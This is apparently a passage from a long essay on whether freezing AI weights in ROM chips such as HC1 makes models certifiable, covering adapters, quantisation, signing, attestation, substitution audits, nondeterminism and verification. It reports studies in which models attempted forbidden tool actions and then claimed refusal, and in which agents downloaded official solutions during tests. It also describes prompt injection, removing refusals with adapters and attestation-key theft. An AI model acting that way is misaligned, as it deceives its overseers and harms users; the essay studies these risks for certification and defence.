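HC1 is partly adjustable. Its operator can set how much text the model considers at once and load low-rank adapters, which achieve much of what fine-tuning does without changing the ROM.

A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights. Call one of these tables W and the incoming list x. Ordinary fine-tuning changes W. A low-rank adapter leaves W alone and adds a correction that comes from two much smaller tables, A and B:

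h = W x + B (A x)

If x has 4,096 numbers and W has 4,096 rows and columns, W holds almost 17 million weights. In an adapter of rank 16, A reduces the 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands them back to 4,096. Together, A and B hold 131,072 numbers, less than one percent as many as W, and the developer trains only those. The correction is always a mixture of the same 16 patterns, so an adapter can't turn W into every other possible table, but training can make those patterns the most useful ones.

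On ordinary hardware, developers can add the correction to W in advance, so it needs no separate calculation when the model runs. *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ROM-based AI chip, where W can't change. The chip calculates W x from the ROM, then uses the same arithmetic units to calculate B (A x) from tables in SRAM, and adds the two results.

Zhang and colleagues tested such a small addition on Falcon3-7B, a language model whose weights each take one of only three values. They added adapters equal to 0.22 percent of the model's size. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 3.8 to 12.1 percent. Some of this gain may only reflect the model learning to give the short answers used in the test, but a score that counts partial overlap also rose, from 32.5 to 40.8. The model's ability to predict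 ordinary text hardly changed.

The position of the adapters mattered more than their size. When the team put larger adapters, equal to 0.37 percent of the model, in four other places in each layer, the exact-match score was 3.9 percent, practically the same as with no adapters. An inspector therefore can't use the percentage of writable weights to judge how much of a model's behaviour can still be changed.

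Developers also use adapters to change how readily a model refuses requests, and researchers have used them on ordinary hardware to remove refusals that a developer had trained in. Anyone certifying a hard-wired model would therefore have to identify the adapter as well as the chip, or state that the chip has no adapter.

Guan and colleagues see the writable part as a safety feature because it could correct errors in the base model or defects in the chip after manufacture. Adapters therefore resemble the ROM-patch registers in microcontrollers, with a similar limit on how much they can repair and a similar need for protection. SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so something has to reload the adapter at every start, and whoever controls that step controls part of the model. A boot ROM could check the adapter's signature before loading it. A manufacturer that wanted the permanence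 of a TMS1000 could leave out the adapter memory, but it would then be unable to make these repairs.

### The etched model needs its own tests

The Llama in HC1 differs slightly from the one Meta released and evaluated. Meta published the weights as 16-bit numbers, and Taalas reduced them to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers (a process called quantisation) to fit them on the chip.

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 3-bit number only eight. Most methods therefore store a scale for each small group of weights and record only which of the available steps each weight is closest to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ROMA*, another design for a ROM-based chip, use groups of 128 weights and recover each weight as

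w ≈ s (q − z)

where q is the small stored number, s is the group's scale and z shifts the range so that it can include negative values. With three bits, a scale of 0.1 and z = 4, the available values run from −0.4 to 0.3 in steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2.

Nearly every weight has an error of this kind. Quantised models still work because the errors partly cancel out, but nobody can tell in advance which answers will change. Bajic admits that quality is somewhat lower than when the same model runs on ordinary processors, but gives no figures. heise online considers the effect unclear, especially for tasks more complex than simple conversation.

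TI's customers had a milder version of this problem in 1997, when TI reformatted their code and they had to test the whole system again. TI meant its changes to leave the program's results unchanged, whereas quantisation alters the results by design and relies on the alterations being small enough. An evaluation of the 16-bit Llama, including any test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, is useful background for HC1 but can't replace a test of the etched version.

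A chip maker could adapt TI's procedure by sending the quantised weights back to the model's developer before ordering any masks, much as TI did with its verification code. The developer would repeat its evaluations on those weights in software, when rejecting them would still be cheap. Once prototypes arrived, somebody would have to check that they gave the same answers as the software. HC1 is fully digital, according to Bajic, so a faithful simulation should match it bit for bit. His plan to use standard 4-bit numbers in HC2 would help, because other people could then run nearly the same model on hardware they already own.

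Models trained with very few bits per weight avoid part of the problem, because evaluators can test the exact weights that will go into the ROM. Guan and colleagues evaluated their design using BitNet, a two-billion-weight model trained with ternary weights (each is −1, 0 or 1). BitNet matched 16-bit models of the same size on standard benchmarks.

### Research designs and the cost of reading a chip

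The academic designs differ mainly in how they store the weights and how much they leave writable. ROMA stores a low-bit Llama model in ROM and keeps adapters and working memory in SRAM. BitROM and TOM depend on ternary weights (−1, 0 or 1), so they can add, subtract or skip inputs instead of multiplying. BitROM stores two weights per transistor. TOM replaces the usual grid of memory cells with logic circuits in which zeros take up no space.

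*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) describes the most permanent design. Each weight becomes a fixed circuit that can multiply by only one number, and the chip has no writable memory. An ordinary computer next to the chip keeps track of the conversation and does the remaining calculations.

| Design | Model | Writable part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMA (Wang and colleagues) | Llama with 3 billion 4-bit or 8 billion 2-bit weights | Adapters and working memory | Circuit synthesis for a 7 nm process |
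| BitROM (Zhang and colleagues) | Falcon3 with 1 billion ternary weights | Adapters and working memory | Simulation of a 65 nm layout |
| TOM (Guan and colleagues) | BitNet with 2 billion ternary weights | Adapters and working memory | Synthesis and simulation for 7 nm |
| Immutable Tensor Architecture (Li) | TinyLlama with 1.1 billion or Llama 2 with 7 billion 4-bit weights | Nothing on the chip | Calculations and small tests on a programmable chip |

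None of these teams has manufactured its chip, so their speed and power figures are predictions. In Li's tests, hard-wiring the weights reduced the logic for a single artificial neuron by 45 percent. But for a small network it increased the logic fifteenfold compared with a conventional version, and the design no longer fitted on the test chip. Li takes this as a reason to make custom chips.

Researchers disagree about how long a frozen model would stay useful. Wang and colleagues expect developers to update base models only every few years, because training already uses nearly all the available data and further gains are small. Guan and colleagues assume a yearly cycle. Li suggests one to two years for stable products, but concedes that Llama 3.1 came out three months after Llama 3. HC1 gives some support to the shorter estimates, since its model was already more than a year and a half old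 when Taalas announced the chip.

Li also argues that hard-wiring protects a developer's secrets because it raises the cost of extracting the weights from $2,000 to more than $50,000. Neither figure is very reliable. Li elsewhere puts the cost of copying weights from ordinary hardware at about $1,000, and in another place says it requires only existing software tools. To read a hard-wired chip, an attacker would strip it layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Li estimates that a suitable laboratory costs $5,000 to $10,000 a day and that the whole job takes three to six months. At those rates, $50,000 pays for at most ten days in the laboratory. Much of the work might take place elsewhere, but the true cost could well be several times higher.

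The cost of extracting the weights could also be much lower. The weights never change, so the chip's power consumption follows repeatable patterns, and an attacker who recorded enough of them might work out the weights statistically. Li acknowledges that this could bring the cost below $50,000. So far researchers have mostly used the technique on cryptographic keys of a few hundred bits, and recovering billions of weights would need new methods.

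The weights of an open model such as Llama are already public, so the difficulty of reading them from a chip matters more to inspectors than to thieves. Ken Shirriff could read the Pentium's division table through a microscope because it had only 2,048 cells, on a chip from the early 1990s. To confirm that HC1 contains the approved weights, an inspector would have to recover eight billion of them from a 6-nanometre chip, and would destroy the chip in the process. The inspector would probably compare the chip's answers with those of a simulation instead. That would quickly expose a wrong model, but it might miss a few altered weights that mattered only for rare inputs.

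### Signing the file

Most models are likely to stay in ordinary files, which can always be changed. A developer can publish a hash of the approved weights so that anyone who downloads the file can detect a change. The developer also signs the hash with a secret key, as device makers do with patches, because an attacker who can replace the file on a website can probably replace the hash next to it.

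The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a tool for signing models. A model usually consists of several files, which contain the weights (often split into parts), a description of the network's structure, and the rules for splitting text into tokens. The tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. It makes sense to cover every file because the same weights can produce nonsense if someone changes the tokenization rules.

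A developer can sign a model with its own key or through Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to an identity such as an email address and records it in a public log. The log makes it hard to sign a second version in secret.

A signature applies to one exact set of files. People who run open-weight models on their own computers often use smaller, quantised copies made by somebody else, which the original developer's signature doesn't cover. Whoever made the copy would have to sign it, and somebody would have to test it again. An ordinary computer will run unsigned weights, but a manufacturer can extend the chain of checks that starts in the boot ROM so that its own devices won't run weights without the right signature. The weights are then about as fixed as the rest of the device's software, and the holder of the signing key can still replace them.

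### Attesting the server

A person who uses a hosted model never sees its weights file, but hardware attestation lets the server prove which file it has loaded. Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

1. The processor's manufacturer puts a secret key in each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
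2. When the protected area starts, the processor computes a hash of the software in it.
3. That software loads the model and computes a hash of the weights.
4. The user sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains the hashes and that number, which stops the provider from reusing an old report.
5. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

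The user's encrypted connection also has to end inside the protected area. Otherwise the provider could produce the report on one machine and answer the questions on another.

A trusted execution environment would suit certification well because the provider can keep its weights secret. An examiner could test the model once and publish only its hash, which users could then check. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider such environments promising but note that they depend on particular hardware and on providers agreeing to use them. The main alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that an answer came from certain weights without revealing them. It requires no trust in a chip maker, but it is still far too slow for large models.

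The provider's physical access to the machine is a serious weakness. In the TEE.fail attack, demonstrated in 2025, researchers used inexpensive equipment to record the traffic between an Intel processor and its memory, and recovered attestation keys. Anyone with such a key can sign false reports. Attestation therefore protects users quite well against a provider's mistakes and outside attackers, but less well against a determined provider that keeps the server in its own building.

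### Detecting a substitute from its answers

If a provider offers no attestation, users who want to check which model it runs can only study the text it returns. They have some reason to check, because a provider can save money by secretly running a smaller or quantised model in place of the advertised one.

Cai and colleagues tested several ways of catching this. In one experiment, they generated text with four open-weight models and an 8-bit copy of each, then trained classifiers on 10,000 samples per version to tell the original from the copy. The classifiers were right between 48.7 and 51.7 percent of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work by others, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98 percent of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same family about 80 percent of the time.

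Asking a model what it is did not help much either. The models usually gave the right family name but could rarely state their size, and a hidden instruction could make them give a false name. Statistically comparing whole batches of answers worked better for large models. For smaller ones, it detected a quantised copy less than 20 percent of the time, even when every answer came from the copy. Checking the probabilities a model assigns to each token was more reliable, but many providers don't release these probabilities.

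*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with a harder case, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Such substitutions are difficult to detect because honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model and uses it to score each answer. For every token, the auditor calculates the surprisal s, which is high if the model considered that token unlikely, and subtracts H, the surprisal that one would expect on average at that point. The score for the whole answer is

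z = Σ (s − H) / √(Σ σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each token. If the claimed model wrote the answer, z should usually be close to zero. The auditor then looks for the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch balance out around zero, which removes most of the effect of honest differences in settings. An answer that still scores above 3 is suspicious. If a batch contains more of these than honest configurations nearly always produce, the provider fails the audit.

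The team collected 143,955 answers, including some from 26 services that it considered honest and from six substitute models. With 200 requests per audit, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent for any of the 26 services. When the substitute wrote 10 percent of the answers, the method detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In the tests with short answers, the batch comparison that Cai and colleagues had examined never detected the main substitutes under the same conditions. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees. However, the team simulated the cheating by mixing real answers from the substitutes with answers it generated itself, and it did not catch an actual provider.

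The audit's failures are the most relevant results for a frozen model. One substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the model that the provider claimed to run. Under typical user settings, the method detected it 69 percent of the time when it ran on another company's servers, but never when it ran on the developer's own platform, even with twice as many requests. A certificate for one release should rule out an undisclosed switch to another. The audit also accepts as honest any service that runs an 8-bit copy, so it isn't meant to enforce approval of one exact file. It also requires the claimed model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a closed model.

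### What each method proves, and to whom

A hard-wired chip gives the strongest assurance to someone who physically has it. Its owner doesn't need to trust the developer's future conduct, keep a secret key safe or check anything at startup. The owner must still trust that the right weights went into the mask, and must know about any adapter.

Very few people are in that position with HC1. Taalas launched it as a chatbot and an online service, and according to heise online the company is aiming at data centres rather than personal devices. For a remote user, a hard-wired model on someone else's server is still a hosted model, because the provider can't rewrite the ROM but can load another adapter, replace the card or send the question to a different machine. The user's best evidence that HC1 is answering is the speed, since nothing else on the market in early 2026 came near 16,000 tokens a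 second with that model. Attestation would be better evidence, and a future chip could support it.

A valid signature on a downloaded file proves to anyone who checks it that the holder of a particular key approved exactly those contents. Attestation extends this proof to remote users, provided that they trust the processor's manufacturer and the provider hasn't tampered with the hardware. Journalists and regulators can audit a model's answers without the provider's cooperation, but these audits give only a probability that the model is the original and can miss substitutes that closely resemble it.

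A model's weights can be as permanent as a TMS1000's program if a manufacturer puts them in ROM, leaves out the adapters and sells the chip inside a product, as TI's customers did. For the hosted models that most people use, permanence depends on the provider keeping a promise, which users can check only as far as the provider's hardware and cooperation allow.

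## Does fixing the weights fix the behaviour?

Fixing a language model's weights determines much less of a product's behaviour than fixing the ROM did. A cash register with a TMS1000 in it kept the same function for as long as it worked. A language model with fixed weights can summarise a contract for one user and write software for the next, because the text it receives determines which task it performs.

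### Text that works as a program

The TMS1000 treated input as data, and its ROM held every instruction the chip would ever carry out. Its four input lines could carry only 16 combinations of signals at any moment. A key press could send the program down a different branch, but a programmer had written that branch and could test it.

A language model's input can contain instructions as well as data. If a user types "Summarise this letter" and pastes in the letter, the typed sentence works as a very short program and the letter is its data. Another user can paste in the same letter and ask for a threatening reply. The weights are the same both times, but in effect each user runs a different program on them. The model therefore resembles an interpreter, a fixed program that runs programs other people write.

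Many home computers of the late 1970s and 1980s also had an interpreter for the programming language BASIC in ROM. The manufacturer could check that it carried out each BASIC command correctly, but could not tell from this whether the programs customers typed in would work or do any damage. A certificate for a frozen language model would be more like one for the BASIC interpreter than one for a cash register. It would also be harder to write than the interpreter's, because English has no equivalent of the manual that defined what each BASIC command did.

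A BASIC program could read in a letter without executing instructions written in it, but language models don't reliably keep data and instructions separate. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a document or web page, and a model that reads it on a user's behalf follows them. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this with the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so people could operate it by whistling. Phone companies solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

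Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes current defences as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the agency's warning that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection attacks completely.

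### One fixed network, every computable function

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved how far the interpreter comparison can go in principle. They constructed a single transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) that can compute anything a computer can compute, provided it gets the right prompt. Leaving out some details of how the input and output are encoded, for every computable function φ there is a prompt π such that, for every input x,

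Γ(π, x) = φ(x)

where Γ is the network. The prompt depends on φ, but the network does not. Computer scientists call a system with this property Turing-complete.

The proof puts a program in the prompt, written for a simple imaginary machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The machine can move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the digit it finds, or halt. The network carries out one instruction at a time and writes down each step, much as a chatbot writes out its reasoning. These steps are its only record of the tapes, so when it needs a digit, it looks back through them to work out what that place on the tape must hold. The method uses an alphabet of 23 symbols and is fairly efficient. A calculation that takes an ordinary Turing machine t steps takes the network on the order of t log t steps.

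No product meets the theorem's assumptions. Qiu and colleagues designed the weights by hand rather than training them. Their network attends only to the best match in the earlier text, whereas real models blend information from many places. The proof also assumes unlimited room to write down the steps of a calculation, and arithmetic that becomes more precise as the calculation gets longer. It therefore doesn't show that anyone could prompt Llama 3.1 8B to compute whatever they liked.

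It undermines the idea that a finite set of frozen weights must confine a model to a finite list of tasks that somebody could check. Real models can only handle text up to a certain length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but there are far too many to test them all.

### Frozen models still have stable tendencies

The comparison with a BASIC interpreter is imperfect because the interpreter ran any valid program, whereas training makes a language model better at some tasks than others and more likely to refuse certain requests. These tendencies come from the weights, and evaluators can measure them.

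*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) provides good evidence for this. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that turns a model into an agent. It supplies standing instructions, lets the model use tools such as a file editor, and shortens the conversation when it gets too long. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and repeated runs without changing anything to see how much the results varied by chance.

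On the larger of their two task sets, Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 93 and 95 percent of the problems in all three harnesses, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, solved between 67 and 72 percent. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome on 13 percent of the 45 hardest problems, no more than an ordinary rerun did. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) similarly found that the choice of model explained nine times as much of the variation in results as the choice of scaffold, although the difficulty of the individual task explained far more than either.

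There were large exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two, apparently because it did not continue answers that hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the others on the hardest problems. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks in several languages, found that Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92 percent of the time in one harness and 70 percent in another, while GLM-5.1's success rate hardly varied.

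A frozen model has a fairly stable level of skill, but evaluators can't be confident of that level until they have tried the model in several harnesses. These tests also measure only competence, and the evidence that refusals are equally stable is much weaker.

### What can change around the weights

An operator can change many parts of a product without touching the weights:

- the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation
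- sampling settings, such as the temperature
- the tools that the model can use
- the documents that the software retrieves and adds to the prompt
- stored memory, such as notes from earlier conversations
- the harness that connects all of these
- the number of attempts and the amount of computation the model gets for each task

A few sentences in the system prompt can greatly change how a model behaves. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models access to simulated tools and asked them to do things that the rules of the setting forbade. In one system prompt they told the model to check that each action was authorised, and in another they told it to use its tools proactively. The share of runs without a forbidden action varied across prompts by 21 percentage points for the steadiest model and by 57 for the most sensitive one. Anthropic similarly reports that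 Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt than with no system prompt.

Tools can change what a score measures. In early runs, Liu and Han left their agents connected to the internet, and the DeepSeek and Qwen agents downloaded the official solution in 71 percent of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the connection.

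Extra computation can make an unchanged model more capable. In a 2026 UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit revised answers. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. An even larger increase added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test.

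Part of the gain on the exam depended on feedback that ordinary users often can't give. The gain was 15.5 points when the software showed the models whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when it didn't. The scoring was also generous, since a question counted as solved if any of the submitted answers was right.

The effect on hacking tasks looks larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For one model, this rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. A certifier who tested only the lower budget could have concluded that the model could not do a four-hour task. Cheaper computing can therefore make a frozen model more dangerous over time, much as it helped people beat the old slot machines.

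### Why identical prompts can give different answers

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. On most servers it doesn't, and the cause begins with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

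0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

If the computer adds 0.1 to the huge number before subtracting, rounding wipes it out.

In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that a model's answer to one person can depend on how busy the server is. A server handles requests from several users together, in a batch, and its software divides up the long sums differently depending on the batch's size. The resulting numerical differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and all the later text builds on that choice. The company also found that a server given exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same results. This means the explanation engineers often gave, that an AI chip's many parallel cores may finish their work in a different order each time, was mostly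 wrong.

To measure the effect, the company gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers. They shared the same first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant routines with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were the same.

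This made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 with the first reproducible version. An improved routine reduced that to 42 seconds, about 60 percent longer than with the standard software.

The same weights can also give different answers on different hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that answers could differ between them even at a temperature of zero. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones greatly reduced these differences. A hard-wired chip might avoid them altogether if its circuits always add in the same order.

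Making answers reproducible slows ordinary servers less than it used to. *LLM-42* (2026) reported that output for a whole batch of 11 requests fell by 56 percent when just one of them needed a reproducible answer. A few months later, *CoRun* (2026) reported 15 to 324 percent more output than batch-invariant methods by controlling the size of each calculation.

The reproducible modes in widely used software still don't always reproduce results exactly. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two configurations each of vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four passed every comparison, but with Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons of every type. Any difference in the scores behind each token counted as a failure, even one too small to change the text. The team's own program passed all 5,488 of its comparisons, though it was slower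 than the standard modes.

Operators can therefore largely solve this problem if they accept slower service. Solving it helps an examiner reproduce a particular failure. But a reproducible answer can still be wrong, and a slightly different prompt may produce a different answer.

### The same model as a summariser and as a payment agent

Suppose a company uses one frozen model in two products for its accounts department. A summariser condenses letters and invoices for a clerk. An agent reads the same documents and can also transfer money. An invoice arrives with a note that the supplier's bank details have changed and an instruction to pay at once, without the usual confirmation call.

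The summariser might report this sentence, leave it out or present the new details as fact. In each case, no money moves until the clerk acts, and the clerk may be suspicious. The agent can make the payment itself, so although both products may tend to follow instructions found in documents, only the agent's tendency can directly cause a loss.

The company might hope that the model's record of refusing harmful requests in chat would protect it. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open-weight models. They wrote matching versions of each request, one for ordinary chat and others for a model with tools, including one for wire transfers. Simple programs then checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as omitting a required approval.

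Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, although it had refused 75 percent of the harmful requests in chat. Command R 7B had the lowest, mainly because it rarely used its tools. It called one for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

The matching requests differed in wording because the versions with tools named the tools. The largest model had 70 billion weights. Cartagena and Teixeira found a related problem in stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six models sometimes attempted the forbidden action and then refused the request in their final text. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check for authorisation.

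Some evidence about the summariser still applies to the agent. The hash still identifies the weights, and tests of how accurately the model reads amounts and account numbers remain useful as long as the agent receives the documents in the same form. Evidence of weakness carries over particularly well. If hidden text can distort a summary, the company should assume it can also influence a payment until tests show otherwise.

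Evidence of the summariser's good behaviour applies much less well to the agent. A year of summaries without complaints may only mean that clerks corrected the mistakes. One wrong amount in a thousand could be acceptable in summaries but ruinous in transfers. Refusals in chat are weak evidence of how the model will behave when it calls tools, and no test of the summariser involves the payment system. The company would have to test the agent separately, with the agent's own system prompt, tools and permissions.

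It could also put a limit outside the model, such as a rule in the payment system that rejects any transfer to an account a person hasn't approved. The rule would be short, ordinary software, and an engineer could test it about as thoroughly as a TMS1000 program. The rule would have to work every time, because Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden actions did not make the models attempt fewer of them.

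### What the certifier would have to specify

Anyone certifying the payment agent would need to list everything that could change the test results. Qin and colleagues' definition of reproducible output already requires fixing the weights, the number formats and any software or hardware details that affect the calculation, but the list for an agent is longer.

| Part of the system | How a certifier could specify it |
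|---|---|
| Weights, including any adapter and quantisation | Hashes of the files |
| Software and hardware that run the model | Exact versions and chip types |
| System prompt, harness and tool definitions | Hashes of the files |
| Sampling settings, token budget and number of attempts | Exact values or upper limits |
| Permissions and payment limits | A list of what the agent may do and which actions need a person's approval |
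| Retrieved documents and stored memory | Permitted sources, and rules on who can add to them |
| Users and tasks | A description of the permitted use |

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model in several scaffolds if the aim is to judge the model itself. To judge a product, evaluators can treat the scaffold as part of what they are measuring. The payment agent is a product, so its certificate should cover the whole system.

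Such a certificate could go out of date quickly. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses have more than two new releases a day. The company could freeze the harness as well, but would then have to do without security fixes. Or the certifier could approve a range of versions and require each new one to pass a fixed set of tests, which would amount to continuing to supervise the product.

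## Can a frozen model be verified once, before release?

Eight billion four-bit weights take up 32 billion bits, about four million times as many as the 8,192 in a TMS1000's ROM. Size alone doesn't explain why people could check the ROM but struggle to check the weights, because nobody could test a TMS1000 exhaustively either. Its 256 bits of RAM can be in 2²⁵⁶ states, or about 10⁷⁷, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 10⁶⁰ years.

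The chip could be checked because its program was short, and a competent reader could see that it treated huge numbers of states alike, so one test could cover them all. The customer also had a specification to check the program against. A language model has no readable program and no specification for most of what it does.

An examiner can try to make up for this by proving things about the network mathematically, testing it on many inputs, searching for behaviour that ordinary tests would miss, or examining its internal activity as it runs.

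### What a neural-network verifier proves

A test covers one input, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many. Neural-network verifiers are programs that try to prove statements of the form

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs. In the commonest example, f labels images, X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and Y contains the outputs that keep the original label. If the proof succeeds, nobody can change the label by altering the pixels that little. The proof leaves open whether the label was right in the first place, and it applies to one photograph.

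Most of these networks consist of units that calculate a weighted sum and then replace any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. Take a toy network with one input x between 0 and 1, two units and an output y:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = a − b

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.8. The verifier first works out that y lies between −0.5 and 1, because a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5. That range extends above 0.8, so the verifier splits the problem at x = 0.5, where b switches on. Below x = 0.5, b is zero and y equals x, which is at most 0.5. From 0.5 upwards, both units are on and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. In both cases y is at most 0.5, which proves that it never exceeds 0.8.

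Every unit that might be on or off can require another split, so n such units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Good verifiers calculate tight ranges so that they rarely need to split, but they still can't solve some problems.

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest one, which had 3,618 problems, each with a time limit. The winner was α,β-CROWN, an established verifier from a group of American and German universities. Second place went to a tool that researchers at Stony Brook University had produced in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

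| Problem set | Network | Weights and other parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Gives aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Ten safety rules over ranges of flight conditions |
| safeNLP | Sorts sentences into two classes | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the right class |
| ViT | Two small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel |
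| VGGNet16 | Labels photographs | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

These are the sizes of the networks the organisers set as problems, and a tool scores nothing if it runs out of time. The largest has about one fifty-eighth as many parameters as an eight-billion-weight language model, and some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The ViT set is closer to a language model because its networks are transformers. Its designers cut them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and the shortened networks label only about 60 percent of images correctly. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 100,000 times as many weights.

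Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. Kaulen contributed image classifiers of this kind to the competition. The best one labelled 84 percent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and robust for 66 percent. Across six classifiers, 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds.

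### Why faster computers may not be enough

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. One of the competition's problem sets shows why verification is so hard. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester created it by turning logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables and is met if at least one of them has its required value. Solving the puzzle means determining whether any choice of values meets all the conditions.

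Manino's networks have one input for each variable in a 3-SAT problem. One output reaches 1 only if every condition in the problem is met, and a second output rules out inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether any input meets both requirements would also solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, and the question is known as P versus NP.

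Many of them had assumed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Verifying ReLU networks is still NP-complete, because Katz's proof didn't use the hypothesis. Lower bounds on a verifier's running time that did rely on it are no longer supported. This may change little in practice, since a method can be faster than exponential and still be too slow to use. For example, a method that takes 2^√n steps for n variables would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for a million variables.

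A proof may apply to a slightly different model from the one sold, because many verifiers analyse models using exact arithmetic, while computers round. The competition's organisers fixed specific software versions for checking counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases could still come out differently elsewhere. Verifiers also have bugs, so the organisers included problems with known answers and deducted 150 points for a wrong result, while awarding 10 for a right one.

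### The missing specification

These problems would matter less if someone could write down what to prove. The aircraft rules in ACAS Xu can be stated mathematically because five numbers describe the situation and the network chooses from only five pieces of advice. "Never help anyone make a nerve agent" is clear to a person, but a verifier would need a mathematical definition of which answers count as help. A developer could train a second network to judge the answers, but the proof would then show only that the second network classified them as acceptable, and someone would have to verify that network too.

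Of the competition's problems, the safeNLP ones come closest to language, and they avoid this difficulty by requiring proof of a much narrower claim. The designers wrote several versions of a sentence, such as a question asking whether the user is talking to a robot, and used an existing language model to convert each one into a list of 30 numbers. They treated each list as a point and found the smallest box containing all the points. The verifier must show that a classifier with 128 hidden units gives the right answer everywhere in that box. The proof does not cover the language model that made the lists, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

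As the designers suggest, a small verified classifier could still be useful as a filter in front of a large model. The proof would then certify the filter rather than the model.

### What a clean test record is worth

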